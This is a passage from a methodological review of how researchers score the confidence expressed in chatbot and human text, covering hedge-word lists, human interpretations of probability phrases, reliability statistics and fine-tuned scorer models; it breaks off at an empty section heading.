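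Other researchers still write their own lists. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses 65 certainty expressions and 70 hedging expressions, chosen by hand, to track how confident models sound over five rounds. The certainty list includes "must" and "strongly", and the hedging list includes "relatively" and "reportedly". Different lists give different hedging rates for the same answers, so a reader can't compare rates from two studies without comparing the lists.

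### Why matches mislead

Some words have several meanings. A program that ignores case would find "may" twice in "You may apply from 1 May", but neither means "perhaps". A part-of-speech tagger could exclude the month, but it would still have trouble distinguishing the "may" that gives permission from the one that means "perhaps". "Must" expresses an obligation in "You must bring a passport", not certainty. Polite hedges are harder to exclude, because "I think you've sent the wrong file" looks the same whether or not the writer has any doubt.

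Negation can cause a word list to score a phrase as the opposite of what it means. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, gives the example "never absolutely totally confident", which a keyword count scored as highly certain. The list had a rule for negation, but the rule applied only to positive and negative words such as "stable" and "crisis". "Never" was also on the list of certainty words, so the phrase contained two of them.

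A match can also belong to the wrong claim or the wrong speaker. In "The capital is Lima, where it might rain tomorrow", the doubt is about the weather. In "Some websites say it's definitely Cusco, but the capital is Lima", the booster "definitely" expresses the websites' confidence in an answer the writer rejects. A program could ignore such matches if it could identify the scope of each marker, but even the best CoNLL-2010 systems often got scopes wrong.

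Markers also change one another's meaning. All of these openings from the trivia game contain "confident" or "confidently":

| Opening of the answer | Readers who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm confident it's | 92% |
| I'm fairly confident it's | 72% |
| I'm somewhat confident it's | 36% |
| I'm not confident, maybe it's | 20% |
| I cannot confidently say, maybe it's | 4% |

A list that contains only "confident" would treat the first three alike. Longer entries can separate them, but someone has to think of each combination and give it a weight. The percentages above are a rough guide to those weights, since each reader accounts for four percentage points. "I am confident it's" got 100%, eight points more than the same phrase with "I'm", which is a difference of two readers.

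Finally, people can express doubt with phrases that aren't on the list. "Lima, if memory serves" and "Don't quote me on this, but it's Lima" contain none of the usual hedges. In one set of English hedges written by language models, 67.5% contained a term from Hyland's list, so a search for his terms would have missed about a third. Adding phrases improves recall, but adding common words such as "so" or "may" produces more false matches.

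### Comparisons with other scorers

Few studies test a word list directly against reference ratings. Pei and Jurgens found a correlation of 0.55 between the number of hedges and certainty ratings, so the number of hedges explained only about 30% of the variation in ratings (0.55 squared). The texts were scientific findings, where authors hedge in fairly regular ways, so a count may do worse on conversation.

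A correlation can also make a hedge list look better than it is. Shao and Sourati labelled 949 sentences from life science papers to compare five scorers, including a count based on 540 hedges. They labelled 237 sentences uncertain, 662 neutral and only 50 certain. If uncertain, neutral and certain are scored 1, 2 and 3, a list that perfectly separated uncertain sentences from the rest but couldn't distinguish neutral from certain would still reach a Pearson correlation of 0.90. Failing to distinguish neutral from certain would matter much more on chatbot answers, where boosters may be more common than hedges.

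Chen used keyword counts and labels from a large language model to test whether four public commentators sounded more certain in months when they were more negative, based on 85 interviews. By keyword count, all four did, with a correlation between negative words and certainty words of 0.851 for the investor Ray Dalio and between 0.72 and 0.94 for the others. When the language model labelled all 32,625 sentences instead, Dalio's correlation fell to 0.206. For the economist Kenneth Rogoff, however, the correlation between negativity and hedging hardly changed, from 0.876 with keywords to 0.875 with the model.

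Chen attributes the difference to keyword matching ignoring context, but the step that adjusts for length may explain much of it. The published formula divides a month's total matches by the average interview length, so a month with five interviews scores about five times as high as a month with one, even if the speaker talks the same way. This raises the scores for negative words, boosters and hedges together, and all three did rise and fall together in the keyword results. The language model's results are percentages of sentences, so the number of interviews doesn't inflate them. Chen reports no human ratings that could show which method is closer to a reader's judgement.

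### Replacing the list with a language model

Some researchers still count markers but use a language model to find them. In one test, a model found markers with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.0. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) used a model to label 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and chatbots. The labels separate "genuine" markers, such as "probably" or "judging by the biopsy results", from "performed" ones that sound modest without identifying any particular doubt. A list of ordinary hedges would probably miss a performed marker such as "It depends on how one defines causation".

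Chatbot texts had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice the rate in either human group (0.057 and 0.058). But Bakhshi didn't formally test the labels against human coders, and the distinction requires a lot of interpretation. The chatbots also had instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", which the human writers didn't get. Bakhshi thinks these instructions reduced performed hesitancy, but they could just as well have encouraged stock phrases about how complex a question is.

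The study doesn't measure expressed confidence either. "Certainly" and "possibly" both count as genuine markers, so a very confident text and a very hesitant one can have the same score. Bakhshi calculates a ratio of genuine to performed markers and takes a value above 1 to mean that genuine ones predominate. However, the formula adds 1 to the number of performed markers per sentence before dividing, so the ratio can be below 1 even when genuine markers predominate. Expert texts, for example, had about five times as many genuine markers as performed ones, but their average ratio was 0.267.

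### When a list is still useful

Word lists can score collections that would be expensive to process with a large language model. In *Expressions of doubt and trust in online user reviews*, Evans, Stavrova and Rosenbusch used LIWC to score 5.9 million Yelp reviews and found that people rated reviews with doubtful language as more useful. A list also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a company can change or withdraw a language model used for labelling.

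A word list's score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. "The capital of Peru is definitely Lima" and "The capital of Peru is definitely Cusco" get the same score. A language model used to rate confidence might score the second sentence lower because it is wrong, which would be a serious problem in a study of confident errors.

Anyone can also inspect a list and correct it. Chen's published hedges include "risk", which economic commentators often use to name their subject rather than to express doubt. A researcher can remove the word and run the count again to see how much of the result depended on it. They could then read a few hundred matches to estimate how many are false, and a few hundred sentences without matches to estimate how many markers the list misses.

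## Do human readers agree on how confident a text sounds?

A lexicon gives each phrase a single weight, but readers often disagree about how strong a phrase is. In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the chairman and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account that Collins quotes in *Words of estimative probability*.

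The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a larger survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts most often put "serious possibility" at 60%, but only 49% of them gave a figure within ten points of that. They most often put "might" at 50%, and 66% gave a figure within ten points of that.

In 1964 Kent proposed fixed values for probability words, such as 93% for "almost certain" and 75% for "probable". Intelligence agencies still publish scales like this, but readers don't follow them reliably. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 924 people in which 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning when readers had no guidelines, and 66% did when the text included the numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) also found better agreement when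 numbers replaced or accompanied the words. A chatbot that writes "probably" usually gives no number, so its readers must rely on their own sense of the word.

### Measuring the range of a phrase

A phrase can cover a range of probabilities even for one person, and asking for a single percentage hides that range. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) measured it in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They showed people pairs of spinners divided into sectors and asked which one better matched a phrase such as "doubtful", and by how much. From the answers they calculated a membership function μ(p), which describes how well the phrase fits each probability p, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

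Suppose that for one person "likely" has a fit of 0.5 at 60%, 1 at 70%, 0.8 at 80% and 0.2 at 90%. To reduce this to a single number, one can average the probabilities, weighted by how well they fit:

W = Σ p × μ(p) / Σ μ(p) = 1.82 / 2.5 = 0.73

The same weights give a standard deviation of about 0.09, which measures how vague the phrase is for this person.

*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that most probability phrases are vague. When people gave the lowest and highest probability a phrase could stand for, the typical gap was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and more than 0.5 for "possible". People also disagreed about which probability a phrase fit best. For 44% of people, "very good chance" fit best at a probability below certainty, while for another 44% the fit kept improving up to certainty. When 20 people described 11 probabilities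 in their own words, they used 111 different phrases.

### The survey behind many current scorers

Researchers who build scorers today often use a simpler source, a 2019 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider of the University of Illinois. He took his phrases from an earlier study in which 23 NATO officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". According to the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, 123 people recruited through social media, mostly undergraduates, put a percentage on each of 17 phrases. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words Dataset* shows that respondents had to say how probable rain was if someone told them, for example, that "it is highly likely it will rain tomorrow". The phrases came in random order.

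| Phrase | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% |
| We believe | 75% | 65–85% |
| Probably | 70% | 60–75% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–5% |

The medians are close to Kent's figures for the phrases that appear in both. The ranges look narrow partly because they leave out half of the answers, and partly because people like round numbers (about 86% of the answers ended in 0 or 5).

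Yona and colleagues used the survey to check their LLM judge. They rewrote 100 model answers to include hedging phrases, then compared the judge's average score for each phrase with the middle half of the survey responses. The two generally agreed, which is useful evidence for these phrases, but the survey doesn't cover "I think", "maybe", "I'm not sure", "definitely" or plain statements. The survey is also about tomorrow's weather, which nobody can know for certain, whereas a chatbot's "probably" is often about a fact that someone could look up.

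### Why readers disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) cite three studies that separated the sources of variation and found that individuals were fairly consistent in the numbers they gave a phrase but differed a lot from one another. Age and nationality don't seem to explain much of these differences. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, analyzed an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants. Americans' estimates were on average 1.03 times those of British participants, and people aged 55 to 64 gave estimates 0.97 times those of people aged 35 to 44. Participants also disagreed on the order of some phrases, splitting almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more probable.

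People are also inconsistent with themselves. Wallsten and Budescu describe a 1988 experiment in which participants labelled the same spinners with phrases on several occasions. In about half of the cases, the probabilities that a phrase was used for varied more within one person than between people. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that individuals are consistent, because the task ran in the opposite direction, from probability to phrase. If someone uses "likely" for anything from 60% to 85%, they can apply it to both 65% and 80% without changing what they mean by it.

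*CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) describes a more direct test in Kucharski's quiz, where participants compared ten pairs of phrases. The last pair repeated the first in reverse order, and some people contradicted their earlier choice. Some choices also conflicted with the percentages participants later gave the same phrases.

The meaning of a phrase also depends on context, including the base rate, which is how common the event is in general. The US National Weather Service lets its forecasters use "chance" only for rain probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%, so they should have an unusually firm idea of the word. Yet when forecasters in the 1986 study read medical statements, they took "chance" to mean 39% on average for a sprained ankle after a soccer injury and 18% for life-threatening effects of a flu shot. A chatbot's readers may also interpret the same phrase differently depending on how plausible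 they already think its answer is.

*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) reports that an event's severity also affects how people interpret these words. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of severity and frequency. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, avoided this problem by using deafness and insomnia, which were about equally common in France. They asked 810 people to imagine a doctor saying they would "possibly" develop each condition, and to rate how well ten percentages matched what the doctor thought. The best match averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

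Participants also said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact. For deafness, 60% chose tact, compared with 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was uncertain in both cases, the average estimates for the two conditions were almost the same (56% and 57%). This suggests that people interpret "possibly" as a polite way to break bad news. However, participants chose the explanation themselves, so some may have chosen tact because they already thought the doctor expected deafness. Severity also moved the average estimate by only eight points, while individual answers had a standard deviation of more than 30. Another study found that cancer patients responded similarly to phrases about mild and fatal side effects.

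How much readers appear to agree depends partly on how researchers question them. Two experiments in Wallsten and Budescu's review found that people who received a forecast understood it as closer to 50% than the forecaster had meant. A researcher who asks "What do you mean by *likely*?" can therefore get more extreme numbers than one who asks what somebody else means by it. In a 1991 study, people agreed more on what 19 phrases meant when they saw them in order of strength than when the order was random.

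Finally, some answers are mistakes. The Illinois documentation lists the answers of ten respondents. One gave "almost certain" 10% and "highly likely" 90%, and another gave "highly likely" 10% and "very good chance" 90%. Both probably misread a phrase or left out a digit. Without the suspicious 10%, the average for "almost certain" rises from 83.5% to 91.7%, while the median rises only from 92.5% to 95%.

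### Why averages are orderly when individuals are not

In the same ten rows, the answers for "likely" run from 50% to 95%, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If 123 people varied this much, their average would have a standard error of 13/√123, or about 1.2 points, because high and low answers mostly cancel out. Another group of the same kind would get nearly the same average, even though two individuals would typically differ by more than ten points. This is why surveys decades apart can produce similar rankings of phrases. It is also why the 94 people in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) put their phrases in a sensible order as a group.

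Researchers who collect reference ratings can rarely afford 123 readers for each text. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much they gain from each additional one. It starts from the reliability of a single rating, r, which is the correlation one would expect between two readers who score the same texts. The reliability of an average of k readers is then:

r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual readers, r, is 0.4, the average rating of three readers has a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, and that of ten has 4/4.6 = 0.87. Reaching 0.9 would take 14 readers. Training can reduce the number needed. Pei and Jurgens' trained annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, and if we treat that as r, three of them would reach 0.86.

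The formula assumes that readers' errors are independent, so it doesn't account for a bias they share. If every reader is a student who distrusts chatbots, adding more of them makes the average more stable but no more representative. A single reader who always scores ten points too low does little harm if they rate every text, because the order of the texts stays the same. But if each text has a different set of three readers, that person's scores make the texts they rate look less confident compared with the rest.

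### Average, filter or keep the disagreement

Averaging readers' ratings works well when they differ by chance around a common interpretation, but it can mislead when groups of readers interpret the text differently. In the deafness example, people who took the wording as tact put the best match at 74% on average and people who took it as doubt put it at 55%, so the overall average of 67% doesn't describe either group.

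Kucharski filtered out answers that looked wrong by dropping any percentage more than four standard deviations from the average for its phrase. If the average for "highly unlikely" is 10% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the rule removes anything above 42%, including an answer of 90% from someone who read "highly likely". If "might happen" has an average of 45% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the rule removes nothing, since every possible answer is within 80 points of the average. The rule is a cautious way to catch misreadings among thousands of participants, but it is useless with three ratings per text. An extreme answer in a small group also increases the standard deviation, so the rule cannot exclude any answer in a group of fewer than 18.

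Stricter filters can remove honest disagreement. Bonnefon and Villejoubert excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness. That made sense for a test of severity, but a survey of how patients understand doctors would need to keep them. Tao and colleagues also screened their ratings of chatbot answers. Excluding people for contradicting themselves or failing a check question is safer than excluding them for giving answers far from the average, because removing outliers creates some of the agreement being measured.

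The third option is to keep the disagreement as part of the score. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a Beta distribution. Their example is "maybe", which could be Beta(2, 2), centered on 0.5 but spread widely around it. They fitted distributions to the Illinois survey and to a survey of 142 radiologists, who disagreed considerably about some phrases. For "possibly", 17.6% of the radiologists chose the range from 10% to 25%, and 16.9% chose 25% to 75%.

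To fit the curves, Wang and colleagues used the method of moments, which chooses the Beta distribution with the same mean (m) and variance (v) as the answers:

α + β = m × (1 − m) / v − 1, and α = m × (α + β)

The ten printed answers for "likely" are 70, 75, 70, 85, 65, 50, 60, 80, 75 and 95. As probabilities, they have a mean of 0.725 and a variance of 0.01625. A beta distribution with that mean and variance has α = 8.2 and β = 3.1, or roughly Beta(8, 3). Ten people are too few for a serious estimate, but the result can illustrate the next step.

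Wang and colleagues calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) by dividing each answer among the confidence bins instead of putting it in one. With five equal bins, for example, an answer marked "likely" would count as 0.51 of an answer in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, 0.32 in the top bin, 0.16 in the middle one and 0.01 in the one below that. They use 100 bins, and their calibration curves are smoother and depend less on the number of bins than curves based on single scores.

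A drawback of the method is that it counts the vagueness of a phrase as calibration error. Suppose a model says "likely" with every answer and is right 73% of the time, which is also the mean of Beta(8, 3). Scoring the phrase by its mean gives an ECE of zero. Using the full distribution gives about 0.10, because the method also compares the 73% accuracy with the 60% and the 85% that some readers would hear. This is a fault in the model only if one holds it responsible for how differently people read "likely". A Beta distribution also can't have two separate peaks between 0 and 1, so it would merge the people who heard tact with those who heard doubt.

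Results also depend on whose interpretations the distributions represent. On a set of science exam questions, Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.20 for GPT-4o when it chose from the survey's phrases and they used the human distributions. The ECE was 0.11 when GPT-4o had generated both the phrases and the distributions. Because the phrases also differed, the interpretations may not account for the whole change. The lower error doesn't make the model's distributions a better measure of expressed confidence, which depends on how human readers interpret the text.

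### The best score a scorer can get

Because readers disagree, no single score can match every reader's rating. A scorer that rated "serious possibility" at 60%, the figure CIA analysts gave most often, would be within ten points of only about half of them. Belem and colleagues score an answer by the share of people who gave the same one, so the highest possible score is the share who gave the most common answer.

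A scorer's correlation with the reference ratings is limited to the square root of those ratings' reliability. The table uses the earlier example, in which a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, and a hypothetical scorer that perfectly predicts the average rating from an unlimited number of readers.

| Readers per text | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
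| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A correlation of 0.75 between a scorer and the average of three readers would therefore be closer to the limit than it looks. It would also be higher than the correlation of 0.52 expected between one more reader and that average. The scorer could achieve this without understanding the text better than people do, because its score is closer to the group average, while each person's rating includes their own habits and mistakes.

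Disagreement among readers also limits how low a scorer's mean squared error can go. If readers' scores for a text have a standard deviation of 0.13, even a perfect scorer has an expected squared error of 0.13²/3, or about 0.006, when compared with the average of three readers.

These limits depend on the texts as well as the readers. If the texts in the example differed from one another half as much, while readers disagreed as much as before, the reliability of a single rating would fall from 0.4 to 0.14, and the highest expected correlation with three readers would fall from 0.82 to 0.58. This could happen with a set of chatbot answers that nearly all sound confident. A scorer may therefore get a lower correlation on that set than on one with many different hedges, even if it is equally good at scoring both.

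## How well do purpose-trained models score confidence?

A model can learn to predict the average of several readers' ratings because that average is fairly stable. It learns from rated examples which wordings get high or low ratings, so nobody has to list phrases or choose weights for them.

### From ratings to a scorer

Building such a scorer usually takes four steps:

1. Several people rate each text in a collection, and the researchers average the ratings.
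2. An encoder, a language model such as BERT, turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on all the words and their order.
3. A regression turns the vector into a score. Training adjusts its weights, and usually the encoder's too, to bring the scores closer to the average ratings.
4. The researchers test the scorer on rated texts that were not part of the training.

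The small model that Tao and colleagues built for chatbot answers has this form:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the vector, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The formula keeps the score between 0 and 100. If w·h + b is 0, the score is 50, and if it is 1.1, the score is 75. Because the encoder processes the whole sentence, "sure" can raise the score in "I'm sure" and lower it in "I'm not sure" without a separate rule for negation.

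Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on examples like these. Researchers can also fine-tune a large language model to write the score as text.

How well a scorer performs depends heavily on the test texts. If researchers split one collection at random, the scorer has been trained on other texts from every source in the test. Testing on a source left out of training is harder and closer to what happens when someone downloads a scorer and applies it to their own data.

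### An early model for scientific findings

Pei and Jurgens fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, to predict their annotators' certainty ratings. The table shows how well scores from SciBERT and three other models correlated with those ratings. The full test set included findings that Pei and Jurgens picked for variety, while the random sample reflects what news stories and abstracts normally contain.

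| Model | Full test set | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on hedge words | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Regression on all words | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa (a general-purpose encoder) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The regression on hedge words was useless, which Pei and Jurgens attribute to how few of the test findings contain a hedge. The regression on all words did much better.

SciBERT's 0.57 is better than it looks. The annotation totals imply that only one person rated each finding in the random sample. If the reliability of a single rating equals the agreement among these annotators (0.67), even a perfect scorer would be expected to reach only about 0.82.

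Pei and Jurgens trained the model five times from different random starting points. The best version reached a correlation of 0.70, and they used it to score 431,000 findings. Picking the best of five probably overstates the model's performance slightly. They then compared 6,586 findings in abstracts with the same findings in the news. The news versions sounded less certain, although earlier studies had suggested that journalists remove hedges.

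### Eight hundred texts from five sources

Ghafouri and colleagues wanted a scorer that would also work outside science and on longer texts. They collected 800 texts, in equal numbers from five sources:

- persuasive arguments by people and language models, collected by the AI company Anthropic
- readers' comments on the website of the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper
- posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's opinions
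- arguments by the language model Llama 3 about whether political statements were true
- Pei and Jurgens's scientific findings

Fourteen coders rated the texts for assertiveness. The correlation between each coder's ratings and the average rating ran from 0.495 to 0.813, with a mean of 0.70. The average normally includes the coder's own rating, which raises the correlation, especially when few coders rate each text. A mean of 0.70 implies a correlation of about 0.45 between two individual coders if all 14 rated every text, but only about 0.24 if three rated each text.

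Ghafouri and colleagues first compared seven scorers. Two used SciBERT, one with Pei and Jurgens's published weights and one after further training on the new ratings. The third was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, that used individual marker words as input. The fourth was a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The other three were versions of GPT-4o: one with only a prompt, one fine-tuned on the ratings, and one fine-tuned on the ratings rounded to one decimal place. In March 2025 they added Llama models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

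On a random split, GPT-4o fine-tuned on rounded ratings did best of the original seven, with less than half the error of the earlier methods. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports an error of about 0.72 for this model and 0.635 for a newer language model that was prompted but not fine-tuned, so fine-tuning may no longer be an advantage on these texts.

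### Tests on an unseen source

Ghafouri and colleagues then trained the scorers on four of the sources and tested them on the fifth. The table shows the standardised mean squared error for each held-out source, where lower is better. The original SciBERT and the prompted GPT-4o were not trained on the new ratings, but the original SciBERT had already been trained on Pei and Jurgens's findings.

| Scorer | Persuasive arguments | Scientific findings | Llama 3 arguments | News comments | Reddit posts | Average |
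|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT, original | 1.91 | 0.83 | 1.56 | 1.92 | 2.31 | 1.71 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned | 2.60 | 2.08 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 1.85 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 1.89 | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
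| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on rounded ratings | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.08 |

These errors are not in points on the rating scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't define their standardisation. They can't have rescaled both the scores and the ratings to a standard deviation of one within each test set, because that would cap the error at 4, and one error is 4.26.

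They more likely divided the squared error by the variance of the human ratings. Two later papers tested the same two Gemini models on these texts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* gives standardised errors of 0.75 and 0.77, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives errors of 0.0427 and 0.0438 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each model, dividing the second paper's error by the first's implies a variance of 0.057.

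If Ghafouri and colleagues used the same method, a program that gave every text the average rating would have an error of 1. The best fine-tuned GPT-4o, with an error of 1.08, would be slightly worse than that program on an unseen source, and Llama-3.2-11B would be only 13% better. On the coders' 0-to-10 scale, the typical errors would be about 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 2.2 for Llama and 2.4 for the program that always gives the average.

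GPT-4o may still rank the texts well but score them all too high or too low, which somebody could correct with a few dozen ratings from the new source. Without that correction, its scores are a poor guide to how assertive readers would find a text.

Fine-tuning also made SciBERT worse on average, especially on Reddit posts. It helped GPT-4o most on Llama 3's arguments and on scientific findings, but the prompt-only version of GPT-4o did better on Reddit posts. With only about 640 training texts, a scorer can easily learn patterns from the training sources that don't apply elsewhere.

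### A survey of 467 people

The 14 coders had guidelines and may not rate texts as the public does, so Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 467 people in the United States online. Respondents saw political statements with GPT-4's true-or-false verdict and explanation. Each rated the assertiveness of four explanations from 0 to 10, giving 1,868 ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, such as an instruction hidden in an explanation to choose 6.

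Each explanation came in low-, medium- and high-confidence versions, and the medium one was GPT-4's original. GPT-4o wrote the other two, with instructions to sound like "a confident CEO addressing your company" in the high version and as if discussing an unfamiliar topic in the low version. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores and the respondents' ratings. The published significance levels imply about 80 explanations in each group.

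| Explanations | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| All three versions together | 0.593 |
| Low | 0.048 |
| Medium | 0.400 |
| High | 0.372 |

The overall figure is higher largely because of the rewriting. Putting a hesitant version next to a CEO's version creates large differences that almost any scorer would notice, and these differences disappear within a group. Correlations are lower among texts that sound more alike, an effect that statisticians call restriction of range. If the scores within a group have a standard deviation u times as large as the scores overall, a correlation of r should fall to:

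r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

This formula applies to Pearson correlations, and the overall Pearson correlation was 0.554. If the spread within a group is 60% of the overall spread, the formula gives a correlation of 0.37 for that group, close to those for the medium group (0.395) and the high group (0.353). A narrower range could therefore explain both lower correlations, even if the scorer is no worse at judging these texts.

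A narrow spread of scores is a less convincing explanation for the low group, because the scores would have to be spread less than a tenth as widely as they are overall to reduce the correlation that far. Chance may be part of the reason, since with 80 texts the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.26. The low versions may also sound much alike, because the prompt asked for uncertain language and possibilities in all of them. Or the scorer may detect hesitation but not measure its degree, which would be a serious weakness in a tool for studying hedging.

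The medium group is the best guide to how the scorer would do on ordinary chatbot text, because GPT-4 wrote those explanations without instructions about tone. On similar explanations, the scorer's ratings should therefore correlate with human ratings at about 0.4.

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared the assertiveness scores with GPT-4's internal certainty, which they calculated from its stated uncertainty. The correlation was only 0.054, which they took as evidence that the model's tone doesn't reflect its certainty. But the three versions of each explanation defend the same verdict and presumably have the same certainty value, while the prompts pushed their assertiveness up or down. The rewrites would therefore have weakened the correlation even if the original wording had matched the model's certainty well.

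For the original explanations alone, the correlation with certainty was 0.140 for the scorer and 0.194 for the human ratings, and neither was clearly different from zero. In a separate comparison that didn't use the rewrites, the scorer's correlation with certainty was 0.3. All of these correlations are weak, but the 0.054 figure makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

### A small model for short answers

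Tao and colleagues built their dataset from chatbot answers to factual questions, where the wording of a single sentence usually conveys all the expressed confidence. They gave GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 200 questions with the correct answers. Each model wrote ten versions of every answer at each of five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Tao and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 expressions.

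Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how confident each expression sounded on a slider from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the answer was correct. Each expression got five ratings, for a total of 50,000. Every survey of 105 expressions included five check items, and Tao and colleagues rejected the survey if a worker's ratings of these items were too far from those of trained PhD students.

Many of the remaining ratings looked careless, so the researchers screened them again. They first identified workers who always gave 0 to refusals, as the instructions required, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of these workers' ratings for each of the five levels. They then deleted every rating, from any worker, that was more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level. Only 12,762 ratings, about a quarter, remained.

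The test set consists of the 1,622 expressions that still had at least three ratings, and each expression's reference score is the average of its ratings.

| Intended confidence | Test items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 64 | 4% |
| Moderate | 988 | 61% |
| Low | 428 | 26% |
| Lowest | 131 | 8% |
| Complete uncertainty | 11 | 1% |

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of DistilRoBERTa, a small and fast encoder. They trained one on generated sentences labelled only with their intended confidence level (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100), and the other on human ratings of expressions that weren't in the test set. They compared both with GPT models that were only prompted. The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

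| Scorer | Mean squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with the decisiveness prompt from Yona and colleagues | 278.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, asked directly for a score | 191.9 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5, asked directly for a score | 183.2 | 13.5 |
| Small model, trained on intended levels | 85.2 | 9.2 |
| Small model, trained on human ratings | 50.7 | 7.1 |

The best small model's typical error was thus about half of GPT-5's. The small model was also much cheaper and faster. It scored one set of benchmark answers in 1.3 seconds on a local computer, while GPT-5 took 678 seconds and cost 53 cents.

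### Was the comparison with GPT-5 fair?

The small model had several advantages that have little to do with how well it judges wording.

The screening made the ratings unusually easy to predict. Suppose the average for the "low" level is 40 and the standard deviation is 10. Tao and colleagues would then keep only ratings between 30 and 50. If all five workers rated an expression at about 65, the screening would delete their ratings despite their agreement, and the expression would drop out of the test. Most of the remaining expressions therefore sounded to readers as the language model had intended. In this example, a scorer that recognised the intended level and always returned that level's average would never be more than 10 points off, even if it couldn't distinguish between expressions at the same level. The version of the small model that learned only from intended levels, with no human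 ratings, had a typical error of 9.2 points.

The screening also removed real disagreement. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable ratings for "I believe the answer is apple", but the screening could keep both only if the standard deviation for the level was at least 20 points.

The version of the small model trained on human ratings also learned from nearly the same material as the test. Its training expressions were those with fewer than three ratings left after the screening, and they came from the same language models, workers and 200 questions as the test expressions. No sentence was in both sets, but a phrase such as "If I recall correctly" could easily be in both with different answers attached. The training ratings had also passed the same screening, so the model could learn the normal score for each kind of phrase in this dataset.

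The workers' instructions included example scores, with 100 for "There's no doubt", 60 for "I believe" and 30 for "It might have been". GPT-5's prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100 based on tone but gave no examples. If GPT-5 rated "I believe" at 75, it would be 15 points off every time, even if it ranked all the expressions correctly. Correlations would have shown how much of GPT-5's error came from using the scale differently, but Tao and colleagues report none for this test.

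The results show that a small model can reproduce the ratings in this dataset with little compute, which is useful for scoring many similar answers. But they aren't evidence that it would outperform GPT-5 on a medical explanation or a long reply.

The test set also has only 64 items meant to sound highly confident, although about a fifth of the original expressions were. Most ordinary chatbot answers sound firm, so a scorer could do badly on them and still get a low average error on this test. The 11 expressions of complete uncertainty are too few to test how a scorer handles refusals.

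### What a test on new text would need

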